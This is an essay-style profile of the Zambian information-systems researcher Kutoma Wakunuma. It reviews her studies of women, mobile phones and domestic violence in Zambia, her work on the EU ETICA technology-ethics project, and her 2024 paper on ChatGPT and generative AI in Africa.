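# Kutoma Wakunuma: from gender and mobile phones in Zambia to AI ethics in Africa

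## Education, posts and collaborators

Kutoma Wakunuma is a Zambian researcher who studies how digital technology affects the people who use it and those who have to do without it. She is Associate Professor in Information Systems at De Montfort University in Leicester, England, and a member of its Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility (CCSR). People who work on gender and technology read her research on women, men and mobile phones in Zambia. Those who work on artificial intelligence (AI) are more likely to know two books she co-edited, which argue that African countries need their own understanding of responsible and trustworthy AI and should not simply adopt Europe's.

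Wakunuma sits on two UNESCO expert groups on the ethics of AI, according to *DMU researcher invited to address UNESCO on ethical artificial intelligence*, a De Montfort University news item from March 2026. She has also run AI workshops for Zambian members of parliament, and in 2025 she appeared on a list of a hundred "Brilliant Women in AI Ethics", as the university reported in *DMU researcher among most influential women in AI ethics*.

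Nearly all the public information about Wakunuma's career comes from her or her employer. The fullest account is her De Montfort University staff profile, *Dr Kutoma Wakunuma*, which gives dates for her awards and projects but not for any of her degrees or posts. The affiliations printed on her articles fill a few of the gaps.

### Zambia, Germany and the doctorate

Wakunuma's earliest listed qualification is a Higher National Diploma from the Zambia Institute of Management. She studied management information systems, which covers how organisations use computers and data. She also worked at the Zambia Association of Chambers of Commerce and Industry, but her role there is unclear.

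In 2000 she received five international awards. The Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes the open internet, gave her one for training in national network management at Keio University in Yokohama. The Swedish aid agency SIDA gave her a scholarship for a course in information technology management. She attended the International Women's University in Germany on a scholarship from DAAD, the German Academic Exchange Service. The women's studies programme at the University of Arizona supported her attendance at a conference in Tucson on the future of women's studies, and the International Federation for Information Processing supported her attendance at a working conference in Cape Town. She was therefore involved in both computing and women's studies well before she combined them in her doctorate.

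Her first research post on record was in Germany, as a fellow attached to the University of Witten/Herdecke and funded by the Initiativkreis Ruhrgebiet, an association of companies in the Ruhr region. The scheme had sixteen international fellows, and in January 2002 Wakunuma was one of three honoured for outstanding research. She also gained work experience at the Chamber of Commerce and Industry in Bochum. In 2004 she went to a company in Chemnitz on a second DAAD scholarship to work on gender mainstreaming, which means checking every policy for its different effects on women and men.

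She has a master's degree in Women's Studies from Lancaster University, where she focused on the challenges of management and decision-making positions. De Montfort University does not give the year of the degree, so she may have earned it before or after the German fellowship.

Her PhD, from Coventry University, is in "Information Communication Technologies for Development and Gender". Her staff profile and the contributor note to her latest book don't give the thesis title or the year of the degree. She was probably at Coventry by 2006. De Montfort lists a full Coventry studentship under 2007, but it also lists a scholarship for the Oxford Internet Institute's summer doctoral programme in 2006, and she had already done fieldwork in Lusaka in 2005, which she used in *Using ICTs to Enhance Healthcare in Zambia* (Wakunuma, 2008). Coventry is also her affiliation in the 2008 reprint of *Gender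 and ICTs in Zambia*, an encyclopedia article first published in 2006. The 2007 date may be a mistake, or it may refer to something other than the start of the doctorate. She had finished by 2012, when a paper of hers on mobile phones and women's empowerment was published with "PhD" after her name.

### ICT for development

The field named in her doctorate, ICT for development (ICT4D), is the study and practice of using information and communication technology, such as phones, computers and the internet, to improve lives in poorer countries. In the 2000s governments and international bodies widely held that ICT would speed up social and economic development. Wakunuma's examples of this view are the national ICT policy that Zambia's government unveiled in March 2007 and the two United Nations summits on the information society, in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. She received an award at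 the Tunis summit. Spending on ICT in Africa passed 60 billion US dollars in 2010, according to a figure from the development scholar Richard Heeks that Wakunuma cites in *Mobiles for development in Africa*.

In the healthcare article, Wakunuma uses Zambia's history to discuss competing views of what counts as development. After independence in 1964, the state created jobs, expanded industry and paid for free healthcare. In the late 1970s, oil prices rose and the price of copper, the country's main export, fell. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank made their help conditional on "structural adjustment", which meant privatisation, open markets and an end to subsidies. Patients now had to pay fees. Wakunuma cites some economists who found that the trade and exchange-rate reforms in these programmes tended to raise poor people's real incomes, but she replies that they left out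 the effect on health.

Wakunuma prefers "human development", an approach that considers life expectancy, literacy, education and living standards as well as national income. Judging an ICT project this way means asking whose life got better, whereas counting phones and network connections may be enough if growth is the only test. The answer may differ for women and men in the same household.

The other disagreement is over how technology causes change. Wakunuma borrows a three-way division of views from Sally Wyatt and colleagues, who study the social side of technology. Determinists think that a technology arrives from outside and transforms the society that adopts it. Others think that technology is neutral and that its effects depend entirely on how people choose to use it. Wakunuma sides with the constructivists, who think that people shape a technology both while it is being made and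 afterwards, and that different users will understand and use it differently. She cites Africa's telecentres, public places with shared phones and computers, as evidence against determinism. Many of them closed, and she argues that this was partly because planners assumed that what worked in the West would work elsewhere. She also rejects the neutral view, on the grounds that education, money and custom give women and men unequal access from the start.

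These objections are reasonable, although a closed telecentre could equally have failed for lack of money or electricity, and the article does not separate the causes. They show that Wakunuma thought ICT could help but doubted that supplying it was enough. She later made the same complaint about aid agencies' enthusiasm for the mobile phone, which she feared was drawing attention away from internet access, schooling and the unequal position of women.

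### De Montfort and the CCSR

She moved from Coventry to Sheffield Hallam University. De Montfort University lists her as a Research Assistant there, but in the healthcare article she is a Research Associate, usually the more senior grade, on a project about technology design and social action.

She then joined De Montfort as a Research Fellow, and became a Senior Lecturer and later an Associate Professor. The dates of these promotions are also missing, but the earliest De Montfort project on her list is ETICA, an EU-funded study of the ethics of emerging ICT that began in 2009, so she had probably arrived by about then. Her project roles also became more senior, from research fellow on ETICA to De Montfort's principal investigator on RRING, an EU project that ran from 2018 to 2021.

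She took De Montfort's postgraduate certificate in teaching. Her courses have covered research ethics for computing students, ICT for development, and responsible research and innovation, and she has led the university's MSc in Computing. The doctoral students who finished under her supervision wrote about mobile banking in western Kenya, new media and African literature, and how ICT research projects deal with their stakeholders. She is also a visiting lecturer at Stockholm University. She advises the European Commission on ethics and evaluates research proposals for it.

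Throughout this work she has been based at the CCSR, a research centre that studies how computing affects people and who should be responsible for those effects. Simon Rogerson, now an emeritus professor, founded the centre, and De Montfort University says it has existed for more than thirty years. *Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility areas of expertise*, published by the university, lists topics ranging from quantum computing and informed consent to the ethics of video games, chatbots and sex robots.

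Responsible research and innovation (RRI) has its own heading on that list. RRI is an approach, promoted in European research funding, in which researchers are expected to consider the social effects of their work early and together with the people it will affect. It is broader than an ordinary ethics review, in which a committee checks, for instance, that participants in a study have given their consent. RRI also covers the purpose of the research and who might lose by it. De Montfort University includes public and stakeholder engagement, equality and diversity, research governance, open access to results, and "reflexivity", the habit of examining one's own assumptions, under this heading.

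This was a fairly small change for someone with Wakunuma's background. Her healthcare article had already argued that users should take part in an ICT project from introduction to evaluation, because they would then feel it was theirs. RRI involves them earlier, when the technology may still be a research proposal. It also applies this idea to richer countries, whereas ICT4D had mostly dealt with poorer ones.

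Wakunuma was interim Co-Director of the CCSR around 2025, according to her contributor note in *Trustworthy AI* (2025), edited by Eke, Wakunuma and colleagues. The note also lists her as leader of the university's Information Systems subject group. It is unclear whether she still helps to run the centre. Her staff profile doesn't mention a directorship, but it lists her as deputy leader of the subject group, so it may be out of date. The university's news item of March 2026 doesn't mention the directorship either. De Montfort University has also begun to use the letters CCSR for a research cluster in creativity, media and social responsibility, which is part of a larger Digital Future Institute that includes Wakunuma as a member.

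### The collaborators

Wakunuma's recurring collaborators include Bernd Stahl, Damian Eke, Simisola Akintoye and George Ogoh. All four formerly worked at De Montfort, and all four worked on the Human Brain Project, a large EU programme that built computing infrastructure for brain research.

Bernd Carsten Stahl directed the CCSR from July 2010 to September 2022, during much of Wakunuma's time there. According to the University of Nottingham's *Bernd Stahl*, he was an officer in the German army before turning to the philosophy of technology, and he has been a professor at Nottingham since October 2022. There he leads the Responsible Digital Futures group, which includes scholars from other institutions. He was a research assistant and doctoral student at Witten/Herdecke from 1998 to 2003. Wakunuma was honoured there during that period, but neither of their biographies mentions a meeting.

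In the acknowledgements of the 2025 book, Eke and colleagues call Stahl "a special mentor to all of us", meaning all four editors. He also wrote the foreword, in which he welcomes the book as a contribution to the debate. Because he mentored the editors, this is not an independent assessment of their work.

Damian Okaibedi Eke, the first-named editor of both books, is a philosopher who works on the ethics and governance of data, AI and brain research. He was a research fellow at the CCSR and coordinated data governance for the Human Brain Project. Like Stahl, he moved to Nottingham, where he is now an assistant professor. His projects there, according to the University of Nottingham's *Damian Eke*, include an academy for African brain data science and research on decoloniality, which aims to undo the unequal relations of power and knowledge that outlasted colonial rule.

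Simisola Akintoye is the lawyer of the group. When she edited *Responsible AI in Africa* (2023) with Eke and Wakunuma, she was a senior lecturer in law at De Montfort and the Human Brain Project's data protection officer. She also co-chaired AI Policy in Africa at the CCSR. She is now an associate professor at Northumbria University in Newcastle. Her earlier publications include a study, written with Ogoh, Eke and others, of how Black, Asian and minority ethnic people in Leicester saw the UK's COVID-19 contact tracing app.

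George Ogoh works on data protection and the ethics of new technologies, such as contact tracing apps and virtual reality. He too was a research fellow at the CCSR, where he supported the Human Brain Project on ethics and data governance, and he is now a Senior Research Fellow at Nottingham. He contributed a chapter to the 2023 book and joined the other three as an editor of the 2025 one. By then, Wakunuma was the only editor still at De Montfort.

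## Phones, the internet and women in Zambia

In 2003 the United Nations summit on the information society committed to "women's empowerment and their full participation on the basis of equality". Zambia's national ICT policy also listed gender equality and women's empowerment among the goals ICT could help achieve. In much of her early research, Wakunuma examined whether any of this was happening for women in Zambia.

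Wakunuma first raised the question in 2006 in *Gender and ICTs in Zambia*, which contrasts the "rhetoric" about ICT and empowerment with the daily lives of poor women, especially in rural areas, many of whom had little or no access to the internet or a phone. A 2008 conference paper, *Policy, ICTs and the Sexes*, compares what Zambia's ICT policy said about women with the strategies it contained. In it, she doubted that the government was sincere in claiming that ICT could not spread successfully in the country without women.

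Wakunuma's main complaint, which she repeated in 2013, is that the policy describes women's disadvantage and the benefits ICT could bring them but doesn't say what policymakers will do about either. She found the same gap in the African Information Society Initiative, a framework for building an information society across the continent by 2020. She cites Jorge, another researcher on ICT policy, who found that commitments to gender equality usually disappear when regulators fill in the details of a policy. That finding weakens the defence a government could offer, that a national policy only sets goals and the details come later.

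### The four-year study

Most of her evidence is in *Implicating mobile phones in violence against women* (2012), which reports on four years of research in Zambia and probably grew out of her doctorate. By then the mobile phone was the only new ICT that most Zambians used, so if ICT was going to empower Zambian women, it would have to be mainly through the phone. The country had about 49,000 mobile subscribers in 2000 and more than 8.1 million at the end of 2011, when it had only 28,992 mobile broadband subscribers and 85,727 fixed lines.

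Wakunuma chose three sites. Lusaka, the capital, had good infrastructure and plenty of people to recruit. Katete, in Eastern Province, had a literacy project that the University of Zambia ran with British aid. Kalomo, in Southern Province, had the Bwacha women's ICT club. The club's funder, the International Institute for Communication and Development (IICD), gave it two computers, a printer, a digital camera, a mobile phone, a landline and a dial-up internet connection. Both rural sites already had an aid project, so people there may have known more about ICT than people in most of rural Zambia.

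She distributed 420 questionnaires and got 390 back, 293 of them from Lusaka. The respondents were 209 men and 181 women. Those who couldn't read, or who preferred to talk, gave their answers aloud. She also interviewed people and led a focus group of six women and three men in Chawama, a poor part of Lusaka. The women belonged to a club called Twikatane, which means "we should be united". One of the men managed the local community centre and the other two used it.

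In the survey, 76% of the men and 67% of the women had a mobile phone. Men also spent more on their phones, with 38% of men and 26% of women spending over 100,000 kwacha (roughly 20 to 30 US dollars at the time) a month.

These figures don't represent Zambia as a whole. Wakunuma first gave the questionnaires to family and friends, who passed them on to people they knew. As a result, 223 of the 390 respondents had been to college and another 92 to university, and only two had never been to school. Poor rural women like those in her 2006 article are mostly missing from the sample. Even in a random sample of this size, the nine-point gap in ownership would be only borderline significant, because the true difference could be anywhere from about zero to 18 points. Education may also explain some of the gap, since 32% of the men had been to university, compared with 14% of the women.

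Wakunuma also sees "little significant gender difference" in who has a phone, and a much more important difference in who has money. One man she interviewed, whom she calls Mr Mathews, expected women to overtake men in phone ownership before long because boyfriends liked to buy phones for their girlfriends, but then said that "own" might not be the right word. This is a problem for any survey of phone ownership, because a woman whose partner bought her phone will answer that she has one, even though he may feel entitled to take it back.

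### From airtime to violence

Wakunuma begins her explanation of how phones become part of domestic violence with the cost of calls. People short of airtime would "beep" or "page" someone, ringing and hanging up so that the other person would call back. One Zambian operator also had a service, Me2U, that let customers send some of their credit to another phone. Both helped women stay in touch but made their calls depend on someone with more money, often a husband, boyfriend or male relative. Wakunuma argues that whoever pays tends to feel they have power over the other person. This is plausible, but she infers it from men's higher incomes and spending, and did not count who sent airtime to whom.

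A suspicious husband can go through the list of calls on his wife's mobile phone. Women in the Chawama group said that their husbands went outside to take calls but insisted that their wives answer theirs in the room. A male interviewee, Mr Getty, confirmed the double standard. He said that a man could walk three or four steps away with his phone, but would suspect his wife of an affair if she did the same. He put this down to culture and did not criticise it.

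The punishment that followed could be verbal abuse, the loss of the phone or a beating. One woman in the group said she knew of wives whose husbands had beaten them just for answering the husband's phone. Wakunuma also cites an April 2007 report in the Zambian newspaper *The Post* about a man who had allegedly beaten and seriously injured his wife. He suspected an affair, and she had refused to give him the PIN he needed to read her messages.

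Another woman in the group had been through nearly the whole sequence. Her husband checked her incoming calls every day when he got home from work, although she never touched his phone. He rang any number he didn't recognise, and if there was no airtime he found some. If a man answered, the husband demanded to know who he was and accused him of having an affair with his wife, even though the call could have been a wrong number. Then he turned on her. She eventually sold the phone because of the constant rows.

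She was going to buy another phone because her parents lived far away and a call was cheaper than the journey. When Wakunuma asked whether the trouble would start again, she replied, "I know… but what can I do?"

This case shows why Wakunuma calls the phone a "new focal point" for conflict, not its cause. The husband's jealousy and his authority in the house did not come from the phone, but it gave him a daily record to inspect and something to take away. Wakunuma accepts that letters, emails or landlines might have had the same effect if as many people had used them. The woman's plan to buy another phone also shows how useful it was to her. Wakunuma sees some strength in that decision but asks what harm it might bring her.

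Few of the women saw any way to stop the abuse. The police had a Victim Support Unit, but members of the group said wives rarely went to it. They relied on their husbands' income, and some husbands threatened to end the marriage if their wives complained. Divorced women also risked ridicule or being called prostitutes.

Wakunuma believes that the men were reacting to a loss of power, as phones gave their wives some independence. She has less evidence for this part of her argument. None of the men she quotes describes his own violence or his reasons for it, so the motive is her interpretation of what wives and bystanders told her. The group included both men and women, which she names as a limitation because some women may have held back in front of the men. If they did, the discussion understates the problem. A discussion among nine people in Chawama can show how this kind of control works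 but not how common it is, and the questionnaire figures she reports do not cover violence.

An earlier summary of the research is more positive about phones. In id21's *Mobile phones and development* (2007), a digest for development policymakers, Wakunuma described what was then a three-year study and gave much the same account of jealousy, checking and forced sales. But she also wrote that for women the advantages of a phone "far outweigh the disadvantages". In the 2012 paper she accepts that phones have many benefits but doesn't repeat that judgement. She may have changed her mind, or the emphasis may differ because the later paper is about violence.

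### Later research on phones and violence

Researchers have since studied the question with much larger surveys and found, on average, less violence among women with phones. *Information Communication Technologies and Intimate Partner Violence among Women in sub-Saharan Africa* (Muchemwa, Phiri and Aladejebi, 2022) is the closest test for Zambia. It used data from a 2018 national survey on 7,355 Zambian women who were or had been married. Among women with access to ICT, 9.3% reported sexual violence by a partner in the past year, compared with 14.2% of those without. For physical violence, the figures were 19.9% and 24.1%. After adjustment for age, education, wealth and other differences, the odds of sexual violence were still 27% lower for women with ICT, but the difference in physical violence was no longer statistically significant.

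This is only a loose test of Wakunuma's argument, because Muchemwa and colleagues combined phones, radios, televisions and internet access into one measure. A woman with a radio but no phone counts as having ICT, even though she has no phone that a husband could check for the names of callers.

*Safer If Connected?* (Pesando, 2022) looked at mobile phones alone. It covers ten countries, including Zambia's neighbours Angola, Malawi, Tanzania and Zimbabwe, but not Zambia itself. Women who owned a phone were 9 to 12% less likely to report emotional, physical or sexual violence by a partner in the previous year, after adjusting for education, household wealth and similar factors. The association was in this direction in seven of the ten countries. Women with phones also had more say in household decisions, which is roughly what the UN summit had hoped for.

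The case of the woman in Chawama shows a problem with comparing phone owners and non-owners. After she sold her phone, a survey would have recorded her as a woman without a phone whose husband abused her. With enough cases like hers, phones would appear to protect women when in fact the abuse had led to them losing their phones. Pesando raises the same problem, noting that women with controlling husbands may find it harder to own a phone at all. The result held under several statistical checks designed to deal with this, but Pesando does not claim that phones reduce violence.

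*3G Internet, Intimate Partner Violence, and Women's Empowerment* (2025), a study of Nigeria, partly avoids the problem. It compares changes in places that got 3G, the mobile network that made internet use on phones practical, with changes in similar places that didn't. Emotional and physical violence by partners fell where 3G arrived. This is stronger evidence of cause and effect because a husband who can forbid his wife a phone still can't control where the network goes. However, the study concerns mobile internet, while most of the people Wakunuma spoke to were talking about calls and text messages.

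Smaller studies have found the behaviour she described. *Emotional abuse among married women at Vhembe district*, based on interviews with wives in South Africa, describes husbands who checked their wives' phones for calls and chats. One wife took this as a sign that her husband cared about her. For *Mobile Phones, Gender, and Female Empowerment in sub-Saharan Africa*, Porter, Hampshire and colleagues (2019) worked with young people in 24 places across Ghana, Malawi and South Africa. They found little sign that phones were empowering women, and thought phones were helping to hold them back, most clearly in romantic and sexual relationships. In Zambia, *Trends and factors associated with intimate partner sexual violence among married women* uses national surveys from 2007, 2014 and 2018 to link husbands' controlling behaviour to sexual violence, but it does not deal with phones.

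These results are compatible. A phone may make the average woman somewhat safer, because she can call her family or find help, and still give a controlling husband a new way to watch his wife. Wakunuma's account of this monitoring holds up well, but her suggestion that phones threaten to widen the overall inequality between women and men looks weaker than it did in 2012.

### Beyond the mobile phone

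In her 2013 essay for the journal *Feminist Africa*, Wakunuma turned from what husbands did with phones to what aid agencies did with them. She thought the agencies had become "too fixated" on one technology. GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, was offering grants of up to about 140,000 US dollars to charities and social enterprises that would get more women using phones. UNESCO was training women teachers in rural Pakistan through material on a Nokia platform. She objected that these projects left out most of what women needed, though she didn't argue that they had failed.

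Among other things, they left out the internet. In the figures she cites, mobile broadband reached 4% of people in Africa and 54% in Europe, while fixed broadband reached less than 1% in Africa and 26% in Europe. Africa had about 2,000 bits of bandwidth per internet user, and Europe had about 90,000. In Zambia, mobile internet followed the railway line and the towns along it, so rural women were the least likely to have it. She also wanted people to have laptops and PCs.

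The other obstacles have little to do with technology. Women had less schooling and less money than men, and they had to pay for food and shelter before airtime. Wakunuma therefore asks for regulation to make phones and internet access affordable for women, and she adopts Jorge's proposal that licensing rules should favour companies with gender-equality policies. Such rules would give a policy like Zambia's something to enforce. She does not say what these measures would cost or which of her many demands should come first, which a ministry with a small budget would need to know.

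Wakunuma's argument about broadband is dated. Her evidence that it drives economic growth came largely from rich countries, and the phone, once an alternative to the internet, is now the only way many people in poorer countries get online, as Pesando notes. Wakunuma knew that internet use on phones was rising, but she expected the price of data and handsets to hold it back. The better half of the essay is her point about money and power at home, which doesn't depend on the type of device.

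The agencies' enthusiasm for phones was also fairly recent. Six years earlier, Richard Heeks and his Manchester colleague Abi Jagun had complained in id21 that donors were "obsessed" with rural telecentres and had not expected mobile phones to become so popular.

More men than women in Zambia still owned phones in a 2023 survey by the country's communications regulator, according to UNDP's *Breaking Digital Barriers* (2024), which does not give percentages. Figures for neighbouring countries vary too much to estimate Zambia's from them. In the national surveys of 2015 and 2016 that Pesando used, 33% of women and 52% of men owned a phone in Malawi, compared with 70% of women and 74% of men in Zimbabwe.

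The article from the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) describes a project close to what Wakunuma had asked for. In 2024 the agency and the regulator opened a computer centre for women and girls at a secondary school in Chongwe, a rural district near Lusaka, with 21 desktop computers and training. Girls' schools in two other districts have similar centres. The money came through a joint programme of the government and the UN against gender-based violence, so the project treats lack of access to computers and violence as connected problems. UNDP reports that the wider programme has taught more than 700 women and girls about ICT and online abuse, but not whether this has changed their lives. At the launch, the science minister promised to pay for the internet connection for one year, but it is unclear who was to pay after that.

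## From European technology ethics to generative AI in Africa

Wakunuma had started work in a second field before her paper on phones and violence appeared in 2012. In 2009 she joined the EU project ETICA (Ethical Issues of Emerging ICT Applications) as a research fellow. In Zambia she had studied a technology that people were using every day, while ETICA tried to predict the ethical problems that new technologies would cause ten to fifteen years later. Stahl coordinated the project, and Wakunuma was part of the coordinating team, according to De Montfort University.

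She and seven co-authors also made the case for this kind of research in *Identifying the Ethics of Emerging Information and Communication Technologies* (Stahl, Heersmink and colleagues, 2010). They argued that it matters because ICT can affect people's freedom, happiness and ability to lead a good life, and because ethical problems can decide whether anyone uses a technology at all. They concluded that policymakers should act early in a technology's life, and they explained how a description of a new technology could serve as the basis for an ethical analysis. They made the same case in *Issues, concepts and methods relating to the identification of the ethics of emerging ICTs*.

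The second reason fits Wakunuma's earlier argument about why many of Africa's telecentres closed. But she is the sixth author on both papers, and it is impossible to tell how much of the argument was hers.

### How ETICA worked

The fullest account of the method is the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Commission's website for research results. The team began with publications by governments and funders, which showed what politicians wanted and might pay for, and publications by research institutions, which showed what engineers were working on. They reasoned that a technology with both funding and expertise behind it had a good chance of becoming real. They looked for broad technologies that could change how people deal with the world, and ignored individual devices. They chose to look ten to fifteen years ahead because a technology in wide use by then would probably already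 be in a laboratory.

This produced a list of eleven technologies. Six are now familiar: artificial intelligence, robotics, cloud computing, quantum computing, virtual reality and the "future internet". The others were affective computing (machines that respond to emotion), ambient intelligence (computers built into the surroundings), bioelectronics, neuroelectronics and human-machine symbiosis. The team also used focus groups, a survey of project leaders and an expert assessment to check that the list was reasonable.

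Researchers at Delft University of Technology then searched the academic literature for ethical issues with each technology. They included anything the literature called an ethical issue, rather than deciding for themselves what counted as one. This kept their own opinions out of the list but made it depend on what other people had chosen to write about. They found a great deal on AI and robotics but almost nothing on quantum computing or bioelectronics, because hardly anyone had discussed the ethics of either. Privacy and autonomy came up for most of the technologies.

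The Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe then led the ranking of the technologies, as its *ETICA* explains. Separate teams assessed them from the viewpoints of technology assessment, ethics, gender and law, and an expert workshop combined the results. The ethics team asked how likely each technology was to conflict with values in official European documents, such as the EU's charter of rights. They thought ambient intelligence, human-machine symbiosis, neuroelectronics and robotics were very likely to raise problems of human dignity, and rated AI one level lower. The technology assessors noted that AI had already gone through two "winters" after failing to live up to the hype.

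A team at the University of Lodz in Poland was responsible for the analysis of gender. After reviewing more than a hundred publications, they concluded that AI and five of the other technologies could improve equality between women and men. Their conclusion was much more hopeful than what Wakunuma was about to publish on mobile phones.

ETICA measured technologies against European values, which was reasonable for a project meant to advise European policymakers but makes its results harder to use elsewhere. The group in charge of the project's final stage, on governance, warned that experts see problems through the habits of their own field and can miss the ones that matter to other people. In one exercise, workshop participants came up with substantially different issues than the project's ethics experts did. According to CORDIS, the project advised industry and researchers that ethical issues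 depend on context and need the attention of people with local knowledge. The team accepted that it might have missed the most important technologies and that its findings would date quickly.

### From ETICA to responsible innovation

ETICA recommended that policymakers set up a system of ethical impact assessment for ICT, a public "observatory" to collect research on ICT ethics, and a forum where civil society could take part. Much of Wakunuma's work over the next ten years was on these subjects.

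She was De Montfort's scientific lead on IDEGOV (2011 to 2012), a project funded by CIGREF, an association of large French organisations that use digital technology. The project examined how ETICA's general concerns arose in organisations' information systems and what the professionals who run those systems thought of them. *IDEGOV Project* (Wakunuma, Masclet and colleagues, 2013), with Wakunuma now as first author, covered the theory, the ethical issues and their governance, and gave recommendations.

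She was a senior researcher on CONSIDER (2012 to 2015), which was about the role of civil society organisations in research, and helped coordinate the project. She was also a senior researcher on GREAT, which began in 2013 and dealt with the governance of responsible innovation. She was De Montfort's scientific lead on SATORI (2014 to 2017) and ran one of its work packages. SATORI was about the ethical impact assessment of research, which ETICA had recommended. Her last and most senior role in the series was as De Montfort's principal investigator on RRING (Responsible Research and Innovation Networked Globally, 2018 to 2021).

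RRING's name points to a problem with RRI: researchers outside Europe have different resources and often different concerns. Wakunuma's background suited her to work on this. Her paper on generative AI, published three years after RRING ended, shows how hard it is to apply a European method in Africa.

### Scoring ChatGPT

Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, sound or code. In *Africa, ChatGPT, and Generative AI Systems*, Wakunuma and Eke (2024) set out to identify its benefits and risks for Africa. They took the scores from an earlier assessment of ChatGPT by Wakunuma's two long-standing collaborators, picked out some of the issues and discussed what each might mean for the continent, without collecting new data.

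Stahl and Eke (2023) made the earlier assessment in *The ethics of ChatGPT*. They combined ETICA's list of issues with two others from the early 2010s. Brey's list, called anticipatory technology ethics, draws on the philosophy of technology and has headings such as harms, rights and justice. Wright's list, called ethical impact assessment, starts from the principles of medical ethics and adds privacy. Since all three lists were about ten years old, they added a fourth, from a 2020 European Parliament study of AI. This gave them 93 issues, many overlapping.

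For each issue, they briefly described the good and the harm that ChatGPT might do. They rated the likelihood and size of each from 1 to 3 and multiplied the two ratings, so a very likely (3) benefit of medium size (2) scored 6. They then subtracted the harm score from the benefit score to get a total. Eleven issues got the maximum score of 9 for benefit, and thirty got it for harm.

In the 2024 paper, bias came from the European Parliament's list, which academics had compiled with European concerns in mind. None of the three lists that Wakunuma and Eke describe as their method includes bias by name, although two include discrimination.

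The individual scores for bias are in an online spreadsheet, not in either article, but they can be estimated from Stahl and Eke's text. They name bias among the main high-impact concerns, so its harm score was probably 9. It is not among the eleven issues with a benefit score of 9, and the next-highest score possible by multiplication is 6, so its total was probably −3 or lower. Stahl and Eke also expect the harms in this group of issues to "vastly overshadow" the benefits.

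Wakunuma and Eke say they kept issues with "a total score of 3 and above". If "total" has the same meaning as in the earlier paper, they should have excluded bias. They probably used the benefit score alone, since they were looking for benefits that Africa could realistically hope for. But then even a trivial benefit would qualify if it was very likely. They also say that the chosen issues had the highest likelihood. Any issue with a likelihood of 3 scores at least 3 whatever its severity, so the threshold would remove none of these.

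They ended up with 40 issues, including bias, which they describe as having some of the highest positive as well as negative impacts. That is hard to reconcile with Stahl and Eke's results. "North–south justice" and "digital divides" are on the combined list of 93 issues but not among the 40. Their absence is strange in a paper about Africa, and it is probably because a method that selects for benefits tends to drop issues that are mostly about harm.

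The paper's last step, interpreting bias for Africa, is more convincing. Generative AI learns mainly from the internet, which has little material representing African societies and languages because many Africans are offline and many records exist only on paper. Its output can be racist and sexist. Wakunuma and Eke expect some of this bias to shrink as developers add African data, and they want AI design in Africa to focus on producing more and better datasets. This makes sense, but it is based on what they know about training data rather than on the scores.

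### What they found

On justice between generations, they weigh the energy needed to train and run large models against the energy AI might save, for example by predicting when machines need maintenance. They also mention compressing models to use less power. On cultural diversity, they hope AI will help preserve African languages through dictionaries, translation and the analysis of old texts and recordings. They warn that models trained on unrepresentative data could spread stereotypes, and that developers could appropriate cultures they do not understand.

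They discuss labour only briefly. They write that AI may replace some jobs and create others, and in one sentence they raise the most specifically African of their concerns, citing reports that OpenAI's development of its model involved the exploitation of workers in Africa. Stahl and Eke describe these workers as underpaid data labellers. Wakunuma could have said more, because she and Tom Kwanya have studied gig workers in Kenya. According to De Montfort University's summary, the two found that workers lacked codified rights, platforms had too much market power, and women were disadvantaged.

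Most of the ethical concerns described in the abstract as "unique" to the African context are worries in any country, including carbon emissions, job losses, deepfakes, leaks of personal data and overreliance on machines. The setting is often different in Africa, and the paper describes it well, covering power cuts, expensive internet access and import duties on equipment. It would have been safer to claim that familiar problems take a different form there.

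Women appear in the findings only indirectly, in the remark about sexist outputs. Wakunuma's research in Zambia had shown that whether a woman benefits from a phone can depend on who paid for it and who is allowed to look at it. The 2024 paper does not address these questions, which also apply to a chatbot on that phone.

### Ubuntu and the Western theories

Wakunuma and Eke discuss their findings using four ethical theories. In utilitarianism, the right action is the one that results in the greatest good for the greatest number. Deontology is based on duties that hold whatever the results, so a developer must not build a discriminatory system even if it would be useful. Virtue ethics is about the character of the people involved, such as whether developers are honest and compassionate. Other scholars had already proposed combining these three for new technologies. Wakunuma and Eke add Ubuntu,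 a southern African ethical outlook, often put as "I am because we are", based on community and mutual care.

In practice, they take Ubuntu to mean that developers should consult local communities widely and judge a system by what it does for the community as well as for the individual user. This is a real addition, because a tool can suit each of its users and still weaken the ties between them. But they don't give a case in which Ubuntu and the other theories disagree. Privacy might have been one, since they say ideas of privacy vary between cultures. They also bring in Ubuntu only after choosing the issues, so it didn't influence which ones they discussed. They leave the details of applying all four theories to future research.

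Wakunuma used Ubuntu more thoroughly in *Charting neuroethics discourse in Africa*, a study of brain research on the continent written with Oluyinka Oyeniji and Adebowale Owoseni. They searched for African research and read it with Ubuntu principles in mind. According to the abstract on De Montfort University's site, the issues they found include distrust, the use of restraints, unequal access to research, and foreign methods not adapted to local conditions. These are much more specific than the concerns in the ChatGPT paper, probably because the authors started with African evidence rather than a European list.

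### Why weigh the benefits

Stahl and Eke had already complained that writers on ChatGPT paid too little attention to its benefits. Wakunuma and Eke think this neglect matters more in Africa, which they say "is not in a position to afford missing opportunities". The continent has too few teachers, doctors and jobs, so a technology that could help with any of these would be valuable. They fear that constant talk of risk would frighten the public, put off investors and lead governments to overregulate. They discuss eight areas where AI might help, including lessons for students, crop advice for farmers, basic health information, and translation between officials and citizens who speak different languages.

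People lose something when they go without a useful technology, and an assessment that counts only the technology's harms leaves out that loss. A clinic with no doctor may gain a great deal from a tool that a well-staffed hospital would consider too unreliable.

It is less clear that too much attention to ethics is a danger in Africa at present, since Wakunuma and Eke themselves write that academics, policymakers and industry there have largely neglected the ethics of new technology. They conclude from their findings that a one-sided approach leads either to neglected risks or to unnecessary barriers, but they did not compare countries or policies that took different approaches. For the eight areas, they list things that AI could do but report no trial in which farmers, patients or students in Africa did better with ChatGPT than without it.

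They also write that what such systems can do is "very limited". That view is now out of date, since the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reports that generative AI is already having a strong impact on entry-level white-collar jobs.

### How far the method can be trusted

Wakunuma and Eke acknowledge some of the weaknesses. They call their selection interpretive and open to scrutiny, note that the study includes only academics' views, and recommend research with people in industry and policy, or on a single country or sector. Stahl and Eke also acknowledged that their scores expressed their own judgement and that others using the same method could reach different results.

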